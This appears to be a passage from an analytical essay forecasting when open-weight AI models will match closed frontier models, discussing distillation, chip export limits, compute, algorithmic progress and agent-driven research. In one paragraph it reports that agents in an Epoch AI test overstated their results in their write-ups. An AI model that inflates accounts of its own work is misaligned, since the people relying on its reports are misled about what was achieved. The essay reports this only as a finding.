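Tighter limits on distillation would have a similar effect, but probably a small one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up their benchmark scores, but that changes to it, through regulation, for example, won't decide who is ahead. It presents data from real use as a bigger concern, because the developers of Claude Code and Codex could train directly on their users' feedback. Open-weight models have many users too, and Mozilla found that they were eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter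 in August. But when another company hosts a model, the model's developer may never see the users' sessions.

Open-weight developers may also stop publishing their weights, because training costs keep rising and anyone can sell access to a model once its weights are public. Interconnects expected Chinese developers to have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, and the effect to show in their models three to nine months later. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the lag would depend on the next-best open-weight developer. If only American ones were left, the lag would grow by about three months, because Amazon's Ergo is that far behind K3.1 Pro.

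A ban seems less likely to determine whether the lag shrinks or grows. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Interconnects doubts that a ban could work, because training a near-frontier model costs little enough that some other country would pay for one and publish it.

### Computing power and algorithms

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, home to most of the leading open-weight developers. How much this lengthens the lag depends on how much computing power a frontier model needs. Kaplan said in December that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. DeepSeek V4's pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, so the difference in compute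 for a single model may be tenfold or less.

A tenfold difference in compute can still amount to months of computing time. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100 processors take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 50,000 take about two months.

Better algorithms reduce this disadvantage for later developers. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer that starts six months later would need about 40% as much computing power for the same result, and the 10,000 processors would finish in just under four months.

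But the later developer saves this much only if it knows what the improvements are. Published methods such as GRPO spread within months, but Anthropic may have redacted its best ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. Chip limits may therefore hurt open-weight developers more in the hundreds of experiments before a training run than in the run itself.

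So far the gap hasn't widened. Interconnects calls it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, given how much more computing power their developers had for training and research.

### Can agents rebuild secret methods?

If agents could rediscover methods that closed companies keep secret, the lag could become very short. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of almost exactly this. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the SDPO paper.

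The agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated both results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO did better, but didn't fully solve the task either.

This is a single method, and the agents might have done better at recovering another. Still, the result suggests that agents in late 2026 can't replace the researchers who come up with the ideas. They are more useful once someone has published an idea, though the newer models' results show that reproducing it still takes work. For open-weight developers, agents probably save more time on engineering than on working out what to build.

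Shared projects could help with the engineering. OpenRSI, a research community with partners at several American universities, is turning open model-development projects into tasks in which agents try to beat the human recipe. In one task, the agent creates reinforcement-learning tasks in five domains for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. A run takes 20,864 hours on one H100, or about 21 hours on a thousand H100s. The project is an early preview, but any recipe that agents improve would be available to every developer.

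Closed companies could also shorten the lag by slowing down. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that each company set limits on its models' pre-training loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until it can better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan supports working on shared measures for such pacing, though he sees drawbacks in using loss. Open-weight developers that didn't join would gain on those that paused.

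### A forecast for Claude Fable 5.2

No formula can combine all these forces, but past lags already reflect many of them. Chip limits, secrecy and disputes over distillation all existed while Moonshot and Zhipu were catching up. A forecaster can therefore start from past lags and adjust only for what has changed.

Measuring the lag requires defining what counts as a match. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. An open-weight model could equal Fable 5.2 on the index and still be worse at a vague assignment. For long tasks, a sensible definition is that the open-weight model finishes at least as many exercises as the other model when an outside tester gives both the same long exercises and token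 budget.

A closed model first had the ability on 9 November 2026, when Fable 5.2 came out, unless another closed model had reached the same result on the chosen test earlier.

The comparable cases are Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro, which all lagged by four to seven months on long or agentic tasks. Counted from 9 November, that range gives March to June 2027. The wider range of two to ten months, which allows for the shortest lags on general indices and the longest on private tests, gives January to September 2027.

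The matching model also has to be released. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. If it kept to that interval, its next two models would come out around 12 February and 23 May 2027, about three and six and a half months after Fable 5.2. A match in May looks more likely than one in February, which would require a faster catch-up than any of the comparable cases.

What closed companies do from now on hardly affects this forecast, because Fable 5.2 is a fixed target. Their earlier acceleration does matter, because if Fable 5.2 is further above the old trend than previous models were, open-weight developers have more to make up, and the seven to nine months from the formula above become more realistic. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the estimate moves towards the summer of 2027.

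An outside measurement of K3.1 Pro on METR's 200-hour tasks would improve the forecast most, because it would show how far the best open-weight model still has to go. The forecast date would move later if Moonshot delayed releasing its weights or lost access to chips, and earlier if a closed company published how it trains for long tasks. If there is no match by the end of June 2027, the four-to-seven-month range will have been wrong, most likely because faster research inside closed companies has begun to lengthen the lag.
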